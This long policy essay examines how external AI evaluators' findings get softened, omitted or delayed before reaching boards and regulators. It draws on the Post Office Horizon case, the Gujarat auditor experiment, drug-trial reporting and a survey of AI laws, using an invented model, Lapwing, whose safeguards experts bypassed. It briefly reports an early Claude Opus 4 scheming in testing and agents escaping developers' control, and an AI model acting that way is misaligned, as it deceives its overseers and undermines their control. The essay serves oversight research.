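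It's hard to tell how well the escalation process works, even from the number of reports that reach the SEC. A low number could mean that companies fix problems early because they fear the later steps, or that auditors avoid the conclusion that would trigger those steps.

### The Swift Review at the Post Office

Britain's Post Office shows how a direct reporting line to the board can fail at the last step. The Post Office is government-owned, and sub-postmasters run its local branches. From 1999 to 2015, courts wrongly convicted 700 sub-postmasters of theft and fraud because of incorrect data from the Horizon accounting system, according to the BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*.

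Tim Parker became chairman of the Post Office in October 2015. The responsible minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, had asked him to re-examine the complaints about Horizon, and he brought in a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, to do the review. Swift therefore reported to the head of the board, which is better access than most AI evaluators have.

Swift and his colleague Christopher Knight finished their 66-page report on 8 February 2016. They found that Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could add transactions to a branch's records without the sub-postmaster's acceptance, though both Fujitsu and the Post Office had told the public otherwise. They were also concerned that the Post Office might have charged people with theft on weak evidence, which could have pressured them to plead guilty to false accounting. They made eight recommendations, including a full review of how Fujitsu had used its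 access.

Only parts of the report were alarming. Parker quotes it at length in his *First Witness Statement of Timothy Parker* (2024), including a passage that accepts that Horizon worked accurately for the overwhelming majority of users, and another that calls the worries about Fujitsu's access "most likely to be wild goose chases". A busy reader could honestly have found the report reassuring. But according to the report, the Post Office still had to investigate, because it had given people the impression that such access didn't exist.

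#### What the board and the minister heard

The Post Office's general counsel, Jane MacLeod, restricted the report to four numbered copies and told staff not to save the document. The full board never received it. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, had prepared speaking notes on the draft for a board meeting on 22 January 2016. According to the notes, the report made "a limited number of recommendations", which the Post Office would follow where possible to show "the highest possible standards of rigour and fairness". The notes were accurate, but a director who heard them wouldn't have learned that the company's public statements were wrong. Parker thought the directors had also seen a table of the recommendations.

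The minister didn't receive a copy either. According to an official note of their meeting on 26 January, Parker told her that Swift had found no systemic problem and that interest in the issue might have passed its peak. In March he sent her a staff-drafted letter about the findings. Swift had reviewed the draft, so the person who made the finding checked one of the summaries.

In April 2016 sub-postmasters began legal action against the Post Office. In June its lawyers advised Parker to stop his review and have the legal team take over the remaining work for the lawsuit. The Post Office Project quotes an adviser who thought such advice would leave Parker "empowered" to tell the government he was stopping, and admitted that this "feels somewhat unpleasant". According to the BBC, the report never reached the High Court. *The Swift Review* (2022), by the Post Office Scandal Project, notes that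 until 2019 the Post Office's case rested partly on the claim that nobody could secretly access branch accounts from outside.

#### The legal advice

Parker says MacLeod advised him to keep the report confidential to protect legal privilege, which allows a client to keep legal advice from opponents in court. He understood this to mean that only people involved in the legal process could see the report. At a public hearing, recorded in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *INQ00001170* (2024), he couldn't confirm that she had told him directly not to show it to the board. He regretted taking the advice and denied hiding the report on purpose.

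In her witness statement, MacLeod agrees that they discussed privilege, but recalls briefing the board orally on the findings and telling directors that they could have the full report on request. The minutes don't record this offer, and Parker couldn't remember it. Even if she made it, directors who knew only that the report contained a few recommendations would have had little reason to ask for it.

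Government officials who looked into the matter in 2020 thought the legal reasoning was wrong. In Cooper and Watson (2020), an email exchange within the body that manages the government's shareholdings, Richard Watson wrote that a company doesn't lose privilege by showing legal advice to its own board, and that he was "really struggling to understand why Jane Macleod gave that advice". His colleague Tom Cooper, in Creswell, Cooper and Watson (2020), couldn't see how anyone would find a "green light" in the report, but thought someone might have presented it to Parker that way. The Post Office Scandal Project's researchers thought the advice, if MacLeod gave it, was probably wrong or the result of a conflict of interest.

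In October 2020 the department's top civil servant, Sarah Munby, wrote to Parker that keeping the report from the board had been a mistake. In the letter, which counsel read out at the hearing, she found it "quite difficult to envisage any circumstances" in which privilege or confidentiality should keep relevant information from a company's board. There is still no official finding on whose account is right. Williams said in July that the remaining five volumes of the inquiry's report were some months from being ready (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026).

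Parker accepted that the Post Office might have handled the lawsuit differently if the board had discussed the report, though he still thought a judge was the right person to settle the dispute. So the failure may have had serious consequences even if everyone acted in good faith.

The direct line failed because it reached only one person. Swift's duty was to Parker, and he had no responsibility to check what the other directors knew. An American auditor has to make sure the whole audit committee is adequately informed. An AI company could avoid the same failure by having the evaluator send its report to every member of the relevant committee and present it in person, with a record in the minutes. The company should also agree in advance that privilege isn't a reason to withhold the report from directors. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already sends the unredacted findings to a board committee,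 which is better than Swift's arrangement as long as every member gets a copy.

### Comment without alteration

Companies often want to edit a finding because they think it's wrong or lacks context. They may be right, and a reporting rule that gave them no chance to respond would be unfair. The American government has two procedures that let an organisation answer a finding without rewriting it.

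Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and mismanagement from inside federal agencies. The head of an agency forwards the inspector general's reports to Congress and can attach comments, but not change the text. Under the same rule, the safety team in the Lapwing case would forward the whole finding and put its argument about account monitoring in a separate note.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, lets an agency respond to a report before publication. It then prints the agency's comments in the report, along with its evaluation of them. The GAO can correct any real mistakes the agency points out, and readers can see why it wasn't persuaded by weak arguments. For Lapwing, the company might respond that the safeguards held in 42 of 60 attacks. The evaluator could add directly below that an attacker needs to succeed only once, and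 that the attack success rate was still climbing when testing ended.

The evaluator's reply matters because an organisation's comment can easily overshadow the finding. Before Swift's review, the Post Office had commissioned a firm called Second Sight to investigate Horizon independently. When Second Sight issued its final report in April 2015, the Post Office immediately published a rebuttal. Ron Warmington, one of the investigators, later told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that the rebuttal was "utter nonsense", and that he and his colleague had warned Parker in person not to rely on it. Parker testified that he remembered meeting them but not what they discussed. The Post Office hadn't altered Second Sight's report, but it published the rebuttal as a separate document, and Second Sight had no chance to reply in it. A reader with little time would probably have trusted the national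 institution over a small firm.

AI companies have sometimes come close to this design voluntarily. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three high-urgency recommendations about gpt-oss, and METR published its own table of what OpenAI had adopted, so outsiders could compare the two and find where they disagreed. Anthropic printed Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 before giving its own view. These cases suggest that the design is practical for AI findings, but because the companies acted voluntarily, we can't infer from them what a company would do with a finding it badly wanted to change.

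A right to comment can also cause delay. An agency or company with unlimited time to respond can hold up a report without altering it, so the procedure needs a deadline after which the evaluator publishes anyway. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and a rule that protects the text of a report does little for an inspector who fears being fired over it.

### Independent selection and pay

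The rules so far protect a finding after the evaluator has written it. If the evaluator has already softened the report to keep its client happy, these rules only ensure that a misleading report is passed on intact. The best evidence on how to prevent such softening comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

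Industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have to submit an environmental audit every year. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The state already required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But plants shopped around, and the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors presumably didn't take them all.

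The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants in two heavily polluted regions. The researchers, working with the state's pollution regulator, put a random half of the plants under a new system:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of the measurements and a modest profit.
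- An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of a repeat check, but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low number. Under the new system, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so the new system had changed how auditors behaved and hadn't just selected more honest ones.

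The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the standard, and those plants could no longer count on an auditor to hide their readings.

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year. The repeat checks may also have mattered. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every check, compared with 64% for an auditor who falsifies two. Random checks therefore deter people who cheat often much more than people who cheat once.

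The Gujarat experiment corrected what auditors wrote but did not address how firms relayed it. Under both systems, auditors sent each report to the regulator as well as to the plant, so the plant could not summarise it badly. An AI company that adopted the whole Gujarat system could still give its executives a misleading two-line summary of an honest report.

The old system's one problem with passing on findings was that the regulator treated its review of the audits mostly as a formality, because it believed they were inaccurate. More truthful reports could therefore also make officials more willing to read them.

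#### Applying it to AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose something similar for AI. Leading companies would pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would have been about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. Evaluators would rotate between companies, and there would be a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with their work.

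The fund would help evaluators that depend on fees, but METR needs access from the companies. A central fund can't provide that unless the companies also agree to admit anyone the fund chooses. This would be a bigger concession than giving money, since OpenAI currently approves each member of Transluce's embedded staff.

Random assignment would be harder too. Gujarat had enough certified auditors to assign one to each plant, but AI evaluation organisations are scarce and most specialise. Random assignment could send biology experts to test a model's hacking ability, which would remove a conflict of interest but produce a worse finding. A fund could instead choose at random among the organisations qualified for a particular test, if there are even two or three.

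Repeat checks are more promising, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator run the same test on it. But competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows deception, whereas competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same chimney. If evaluators lost pay whenever a second team disagreed with them, they might start reporting whatever most teams would say. Linking pay to accuracy would be safer for simple measurements, such as how often an attack gets past a safeguard.

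### Designs against distortions

These designs protect findings at different stages, so a company would need several of them:

| Design | Distortions it helps prevent | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reports directly to a board committee | Wrong recipient; omission and softening by management | One person controls the report, as at the Post Office |
| The evaluator must tell the committee about its disagreements with management | Omission and reframing | Directors don't understand the disagreement or don't follow it up |
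| Unresolved problems go to the board and then to a regulator by fixed deadlines | Delay; wrong recipient | The evaluator avoids the conclusion that starts the process, or the company sends a mild notice on time |
| The organisation can comment on the finding but not change it | Omission and softening | The comment overshadows the finding, or arrives late |
| The evaluator answers the comment in the same report | Reframing | Busy readers see only a summary |
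| Someone else chooses and pays the evaluator, and a second team repeats some tests | Softening by the evaluator itself | The company relays an honest report badly |

AI companies lack several of the conditions that make these rules work elsewhere, the first being a settled standard for how serious a finding is. When a financial auditor says that an error is material or that the accounts need a non-standard report, other accountants know roughly what that means. Section 10A uses both ideas to define when a problem must go to the board. AI evaluators have no equivalent. METR couldn't learn what results would count as High capability in gpt-oss, because OpenAI said it made that judgement holistically. Without a standard, a duty to report "serious" findings would lead to arguments about whether each one was serious.

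AI also has no regulator with the SEC's role. Some AI laws make companies report to the authorities, but the last step of section 10A needs an agency that accepts a report directly from the evaluator, understands it and can act within days. The Gujarat regulator's habit of skimming audits shows that receiving reports isn't enough. An agency without its own technical staff would probably have to ask the company what a finding about Lapwing meant, which would make the company an intermediary again, as the rule was supposed to prevent.

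Auditors also have more leverage than AI evaluators because a listed company must be audited. If its auditor resigns, the company has to find another, and investors will want to know why the first one left. An AI company can often release a model without replacing an evaluator that quits, so the threat of resignation is much weaker. Making outside evaluation a condition of release would change this, but only if the company couldn't choose a more agreeable evaluator.

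A company could adopt some of these designs now, without a regulator or new standards. It could send every evaluator's full report to a board committee, include the evaluator's disagreements with staff, and print its own objections next to the finding instead of editing it. Directors would have more to read, and the company could no longer make an awkward finding look milder before the board reads it. Outsiders would therefore learn something about the company from its willingness to adopt these rules.

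## What do AI laws and voluntary accords require companies to pass on?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly regulate what a company publishes or sends to the authorities. They contain few rules about what staff tell executives or directors, so an employee who softens the Lapwing finding in an internal memo probably breaks none of these laws. The laws differ on whether anyone outside the company must receive the evaluator's own report. Most of the American rules haven't taken effect yet.

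| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who must receive the outsider's own report | Must the company respond to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (large online platforms) | In force | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | Yes, within a month, unless the audit is fully positive |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In force for companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office, if confidentiality terms allow | It must explain whether and how the evaluator influenced its decision |
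| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Nobody | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | The public and two state offices, with redactions | No |
| California SB 813 | State must set criteria for evaluators by January 2028 | Nobody | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | The audited company | No |
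| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | A committee of the company's board | The committee should ensure that the company fixes problems |

### The European precedent

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, not AI developers, but it is a useful precedent because companies have published audits under it since 2024. Under Article 37, each very large platform or search engine pays an independent firm to audit it every year. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has one month to adopt a separate report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to give reasons and describe what it will do instead.

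Under Article 42, the platform sends both reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit. It can remove confidential information and anything that would expose a security weakness from the public version, but the regulators get the complete text and the reasons for the removals. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

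A company can't easily soften a "negative" opinion, because the word has a fixed meaning and the auditor's report is public. Only regulators receive the reasons for redactions, so they can check whether a redaction removed a trade secret or something embarrassing, but the public can't.

The weakness of these rules is that findings become public slowly. The first group of platforms came under the rules in late August 2023, and their first audits appeared in late November 2024. If an auditor found a failure from the opening weeks, the public learned about it about fifteen months later. That delay may be acceptable for a platform's complaints procedure, but the advice to hold back Lapwing would be useless by then.

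### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. For the most capable models, companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must use independent external evaluators as well as their own tests. They don't need external evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find any who are qualified.

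The company describes its assessment in a Model Report, which it sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model in Europe. The Model Report must include any available reports from the external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead, and whether and how the evaluators' input informed that decision.

An explanation under the second requirement would show whether the UK AI Security Institute's result had any effect on the release of GPT-6 Astra, which outsiders couldn't determine. Only the AI Office is entitled to that explanation, though. The public gets a summary of the Model Report, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce severe risks. The company writes the explanation itself, and an official would need the company's internal records to check it.

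The exception for confidentiality is awkward because the company often writes the confidentiality agreement. If the agreement doesn't allow the evaluator's report to go to regulators, the AI Office may receive only the company's account of it. A company that wants to be open can avoid this by adding one sentence to the agreement that allows regulators to receive the report.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request, among other things.

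### What American companies must publish at release

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar apart from Illinois's audit provisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they share the same core template, so the Illinois text is a reasonable guide to all three.

The strictest duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It can do this in a system card.

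The developer of Lapwing could meet the last requirement by writing that two outside experts had tested the safeguards for ten days. It wouldn't have to publish the evaluator's conclusion unless the evaluator's work was part of the company's own risk assessment, and even then a summary in the company's words would be enough. It would have no duty to include the evaluator's caveats or the advice to delay.

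#### Misleading statements

Illinois and California both prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The statement "The safeguards held in 42 of 60 attacks by experts" is true, but a court might find it misleading if the company knew that the attackers' success rate was still climbing.

There is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This is fair to a company that makes an honest mistake, but it could also cover statements that are wrong because findings lost detail as staff passed them on. Suppose the communications team wrote a public statement from a two-line briefing that left out a caveat. The team acted in good faith, and the company could argue that relying on its own safety staff was reasonable. The worse a company is at passing on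 findings internally, the easier it may be for the people who write its public statements to say honestly that they didn't know.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes more than one might expect. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
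- carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Lapwing finding concerns a human attacker who obtains code from the model and uses it himself. This case may not fit any of these descriptions, even if the attack on the water plant killed hundreds of people. If it doesn't, a company could misdescribe the finding without breaking this rule, though it might still break consumer-protection law.

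Few test results will trigger the laws' incident-reporting rules, either. In Illinois, most kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but not if the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The scheming Apollo found when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 would therefore not have been a reportable incident.

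Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. That might be less than a week's delay to a major release would cost, and the company would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

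### The Illinois audits

From January 2028, large developers will also have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Illinois law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

The auditor must check the company's procedures, including whether the company follows its published safety framework, but doesn't have to test any models. None of the evaluators OpenAI embedded in late 2026 was due to check procedures in this way. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework.

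The rule against misleading statements is in the same section of the law, so the audit covers it. This could make the audit very useful for checking how a company describes outside findings. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, so it could compare the evaluator's original report on Lapwing with the summary in the system card. But the law doesn't specifically require this comparison, and a busy auditor might check only that a summary exists.

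A company that breaks its own framework can also be fined. If the framework promised that every external report would go in full to the safety committee, sending only a summary would be a violation. But the company writes the framework, so it could avoid a violation by promising less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, doesn't require the Safety Advisory Group to read an evaluator's own text.

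#### Who sees the audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary. Readers can compare the summary with the auditor's report. The company can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must keep the unredacted report and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

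This is better for the public than the Digital Services Act, under which only regulators receive the reasons for redactions, but it is worse for the authorities. Under the Illinois law, the company sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can request access to the report "with redactions". The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to see the full text sometimes, but it doesn't clearly give them a right to it.

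The company can also stop the auditor from copying documents or taking them away, and can restrict note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who had to leave her notes behind would struggle to prove later that the company had removed something important.

If the auditor finds material deviations from the Illinois law, it must include recommendations in its report, but the company doesn't have to respond to them. European platforms have to accept each recommendation or explain why not. Illinois could add the same requirement with little extra work for the company, which already publishes the report. The Illinois law also doesn't require anyone to give the report to the board.

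The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Polluting plants in Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment there, and many of their audits contained false readings. Illinois has added some protection by making the audits public, but nobody has to repeat the auditor's checks.

### California's rules for auditors

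California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any AI company to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must have expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has to consider whether an organisation can reach conclusions and make recommendations free from the control of the company it assesses. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires each organisation to report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but doesn't require it to report what it found at any company.

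AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must include the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and ways to fix each deficiency. The auditor must also describe anything within the scope that it didn't assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access.

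That last requirement would preserve caveats that tend to disappear, such as the one that nobody had tested Lapwing's account monitoring. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, which could receive a thorough and candid report and publish only a short statement that it had passed an audit. The auditor has to keep its evidence for at least ten years, which may help a later investigation.

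An earlier draft of the law would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final version doesn't include that restriction, so what an auditor can tell the public will probably depend on contracts.

California's AB 1405 defines auditor independence more strictly than the Illinois law. It prohibits any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, belongs to a company that helps clients adopt Claude. If Faculty wanted to audit Anthropic's compliance, it might satisfy the Illinois rule on financial interests but would find it harder to show that it was independent under AB 1405.

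These laws could matter more if California requires audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### When employees can speak up

An employee who sees a finding change on its way to the board may be able to report it. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. California's SB 53 already provides very similar protection.

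The protection depends on whom the employee tells. In Illinois, the permitted recipients are the state agency, the attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. External evaluators and journalists aren't on the list.

This distinction matters in cases like that of Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. Under rules like these, any warnings he gave his managers about monitoring might be protected, but his conversations with METR probably wouldn't be. OpenAI denies dismissing him for raising concerns. Other employment laws may also apply.

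The protection also depends on what has gone wrong. If a safety team tells the board that the Lapwing finding is minor, nobody has necessarily broken the law. To be protected, an employee would have to argue that the finding itself revealed a catastrophic danger, and she might not be sure that it did. An engineer who knows only that a summary dropped a caveat has a weak claim to protection.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company must give the employee who reports a concern monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in them. This is one of the few provisions that require companies to inform the board, and it lets employees bypass the managers who would normally summarise a finding. But a company can receive an evaluator's report and launch the model before the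 next quarterly update to directors is due.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and voluntary, but it gives a board committee a clearer role in receiving outside findings than the state laws do.

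The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's wording. Each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended. It will also designate an independent board committee to "receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

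Read literally, this means evaluators report to the directors themselves, much as financial auditors do. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, for example, gives a board committee the unredacted findings.

A company could also follow the accord much less faithfully. The quoted passages don't specify whether the committee gets the evaluator's full report or a summary, whether management can edit it first, or how soon it must arrive. They don't require companies to publish anything. The evaluator's task is only to check whether controls work as intended, so a finding that a model has a dangerous new capability might fall outside it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and the accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later.

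Nobody can enforce the accord directly. But a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord might face a claim under the general laws against deceptive business practices, which California is now using against OpenAI.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about safety. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court has ruled on the claims.

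Some of Bonta's allegations concern how OpenAI responded to warnings. In his newsletter, as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, he wrote that the company "disregarded red flags". He also blamed the attack on a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither published statement identifies a particular warning or who received it. If the red flags reached executives who then carried on, the problem was their judgement, not how staff passed on findings.

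Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. Pravda.ru isn't a reliable outlet, and the Associated Press and AFP reports don't mention this allegation, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. He also said the company takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

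Public officials can distort findings too. California's complaint against OpenAI cites more than 80 times that the company told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Not all of them were confirmed cyberattacks, but Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 similar attacks.

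The state is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state served the company with an investigative subpoena in October and could seek more internal documents as the case proceeds. Emails and briefings from before the attack might show which warnings reached OpenAI's leaders and in what form, but the public will see them only if they become part of the court record.

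## How can anyone check that a finding arrived intact?

Lawsuits can reveal emails that show what happened to a warning, but only long afterwards and only when something has gone badly wrong. A routine check requires someone to compare the evaluator's version of a finding with the company's, using fixed rules. Medical researchers can make this kind of comparison for drug trials because drug companies must give the American regulator results that they might prefer not to publish.

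### What the regulator knew and what doctors read

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it will use in its application, specify the methods in advance, and hand over the results, good or bad. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

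To code the FDA's version of each trial, they used the agency's judgement of whether the drug had beaten a placebo on the primary outcome, the main measure the company had named in advance. Few journal articles identified a primary outcome, so to code the articles they used the comparison with placebo that each one reported first.

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive, and journals published 37 of those. The other 36 trials had negative or questionable results. Journals reported only three of them that way, published 11 in articles that made the drug look effective, and never published the remaining 22. A doctor who read about all 51 published trials would therefore have seen 48 (94%) reported as positive.

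Omission and reframing contributed about equally. If journals had left out the same trials but reported the rest accurately, 37 of 51 trials (73%) would have looked positive. Reframing another 11 as positive raised that to 94%. Nine of those 11 articles left out the disappointing primary result, and the other two put a more favourable result ahead of it.

The method measures distortion but doesn't identify who caused it. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors and companies had held articles back or editors had rejected them. A comparison of AI findings would have the same limit, because a caveat can disappear at any of the several steps by which a finding is passed on.

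Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined where distortion occurs in articles about 72 trials in which the treatment made no statistically significant difference to the primary outcome. They defined "spin" as any reporting strategy, whatever its motive, that highlights a benefit anyway or distracts from the result. Two readers appraised each article with a standard form. They found spin in the results section of 29% of the articles, in the main conclusions of 50%, and in the abstract's conclusions in 58%. Spin was most common in the abstract's conclusions, which are what busy people read, so anyone who checks a company's report should start with its executive summary.

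Expertise doesn't seem to protect readers from spin. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment with 300 clinicians, including some who had run trials or written trial reports. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial with a non-significant primary outcome. The half whose abstracts contained spin rated the treatment as more beneficial than the other half did. A technically able safety committee might be just as easy to mislead.

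Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs on a slightly revised count. Six of the other eight were never published, including all five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone. The remaining two appeared only in an article that pooled them, changed the statistical method and reported a positive result. By the time these drugs reached the market, many journals had begun to require that trials be registered in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. The researchers think these rules played a major part in the improvement, though bad publicity about hidden trials might have been enough.

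### Comparing claims one by one

Checking an AI finding in the same way takes three steps:

1. The evaluator lists its separate claims before anyone at the company writes a summary, and marks as critical those that matter most to the decision.
2. Two people who didn't write the summary independently mark each claim as kept, weakened, reframed or missing, then settle their differences.
3. They record when the evaluator delivered the finding, when the decision-maker received it, and when she decided.

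The evaluator should choose the critical claims before handing over the findings, because anyone who later drops a claim has a reason to call it minor.

Suppose two employees each summarise the finding about Lapwing, the invented model, for the safety committee. The long summary reads:

> "Two outside experts spent ten days attacking a near-final version of Lapwing, in English only. They got past the safeguards in 18 of 60 attempts, and the rate was still climbing when they stopped. They are highly confident that the bypass works, but not highly confident about how often less skilled attackers would succeed. They didn't test account monitoring. They advise delaying general release until we repair the safeguard and they retest it."

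The short summary reads:

> "Outside experts got past Lapwing's safeguards and obtained working attack code for industrial control systems. The safeguards held in 42 of 60 attempts. The experts advise us to repair the safeguard before general release."

| The evaluator's claim | Long summary | Short summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A skilled attacker can get past the safeguards | Kept | Kept |
| 2. The attacker obtains working attack code for industrial control systems | Missing | Kept |
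| 3. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 60 attempts | Kept | Reframed |
| 4. The success rate was still climbing | Kept | Missing |
| 5. Two experts tested for ten days | Kept | Missing |
| 6. They tested a near-final version, in English only | Kept | Missing |
| 7. They didn't test account monitoring | Kept | Missing |
| 8. Confidence is high that the bypass works | Kept | Missing |
| 9. Confidence is low about less skilled attackers | Kept | Missing |
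| 10. Hold general release until repair and retest | Kept | Weakened |

The long summary keeps 90% of the claims and the short one keeps 20%, but the long one leaves out what the attackers obtained. Getting past a model's safeguards sometimes yields only something minor, such as a rude joke, so a committee that reads the long summary might think the advice to hold the release is excessive and reject it. A committee that reads the short summary at least knows that the finding concerns attacks on infrastructure, and has good reason to ask for the details.

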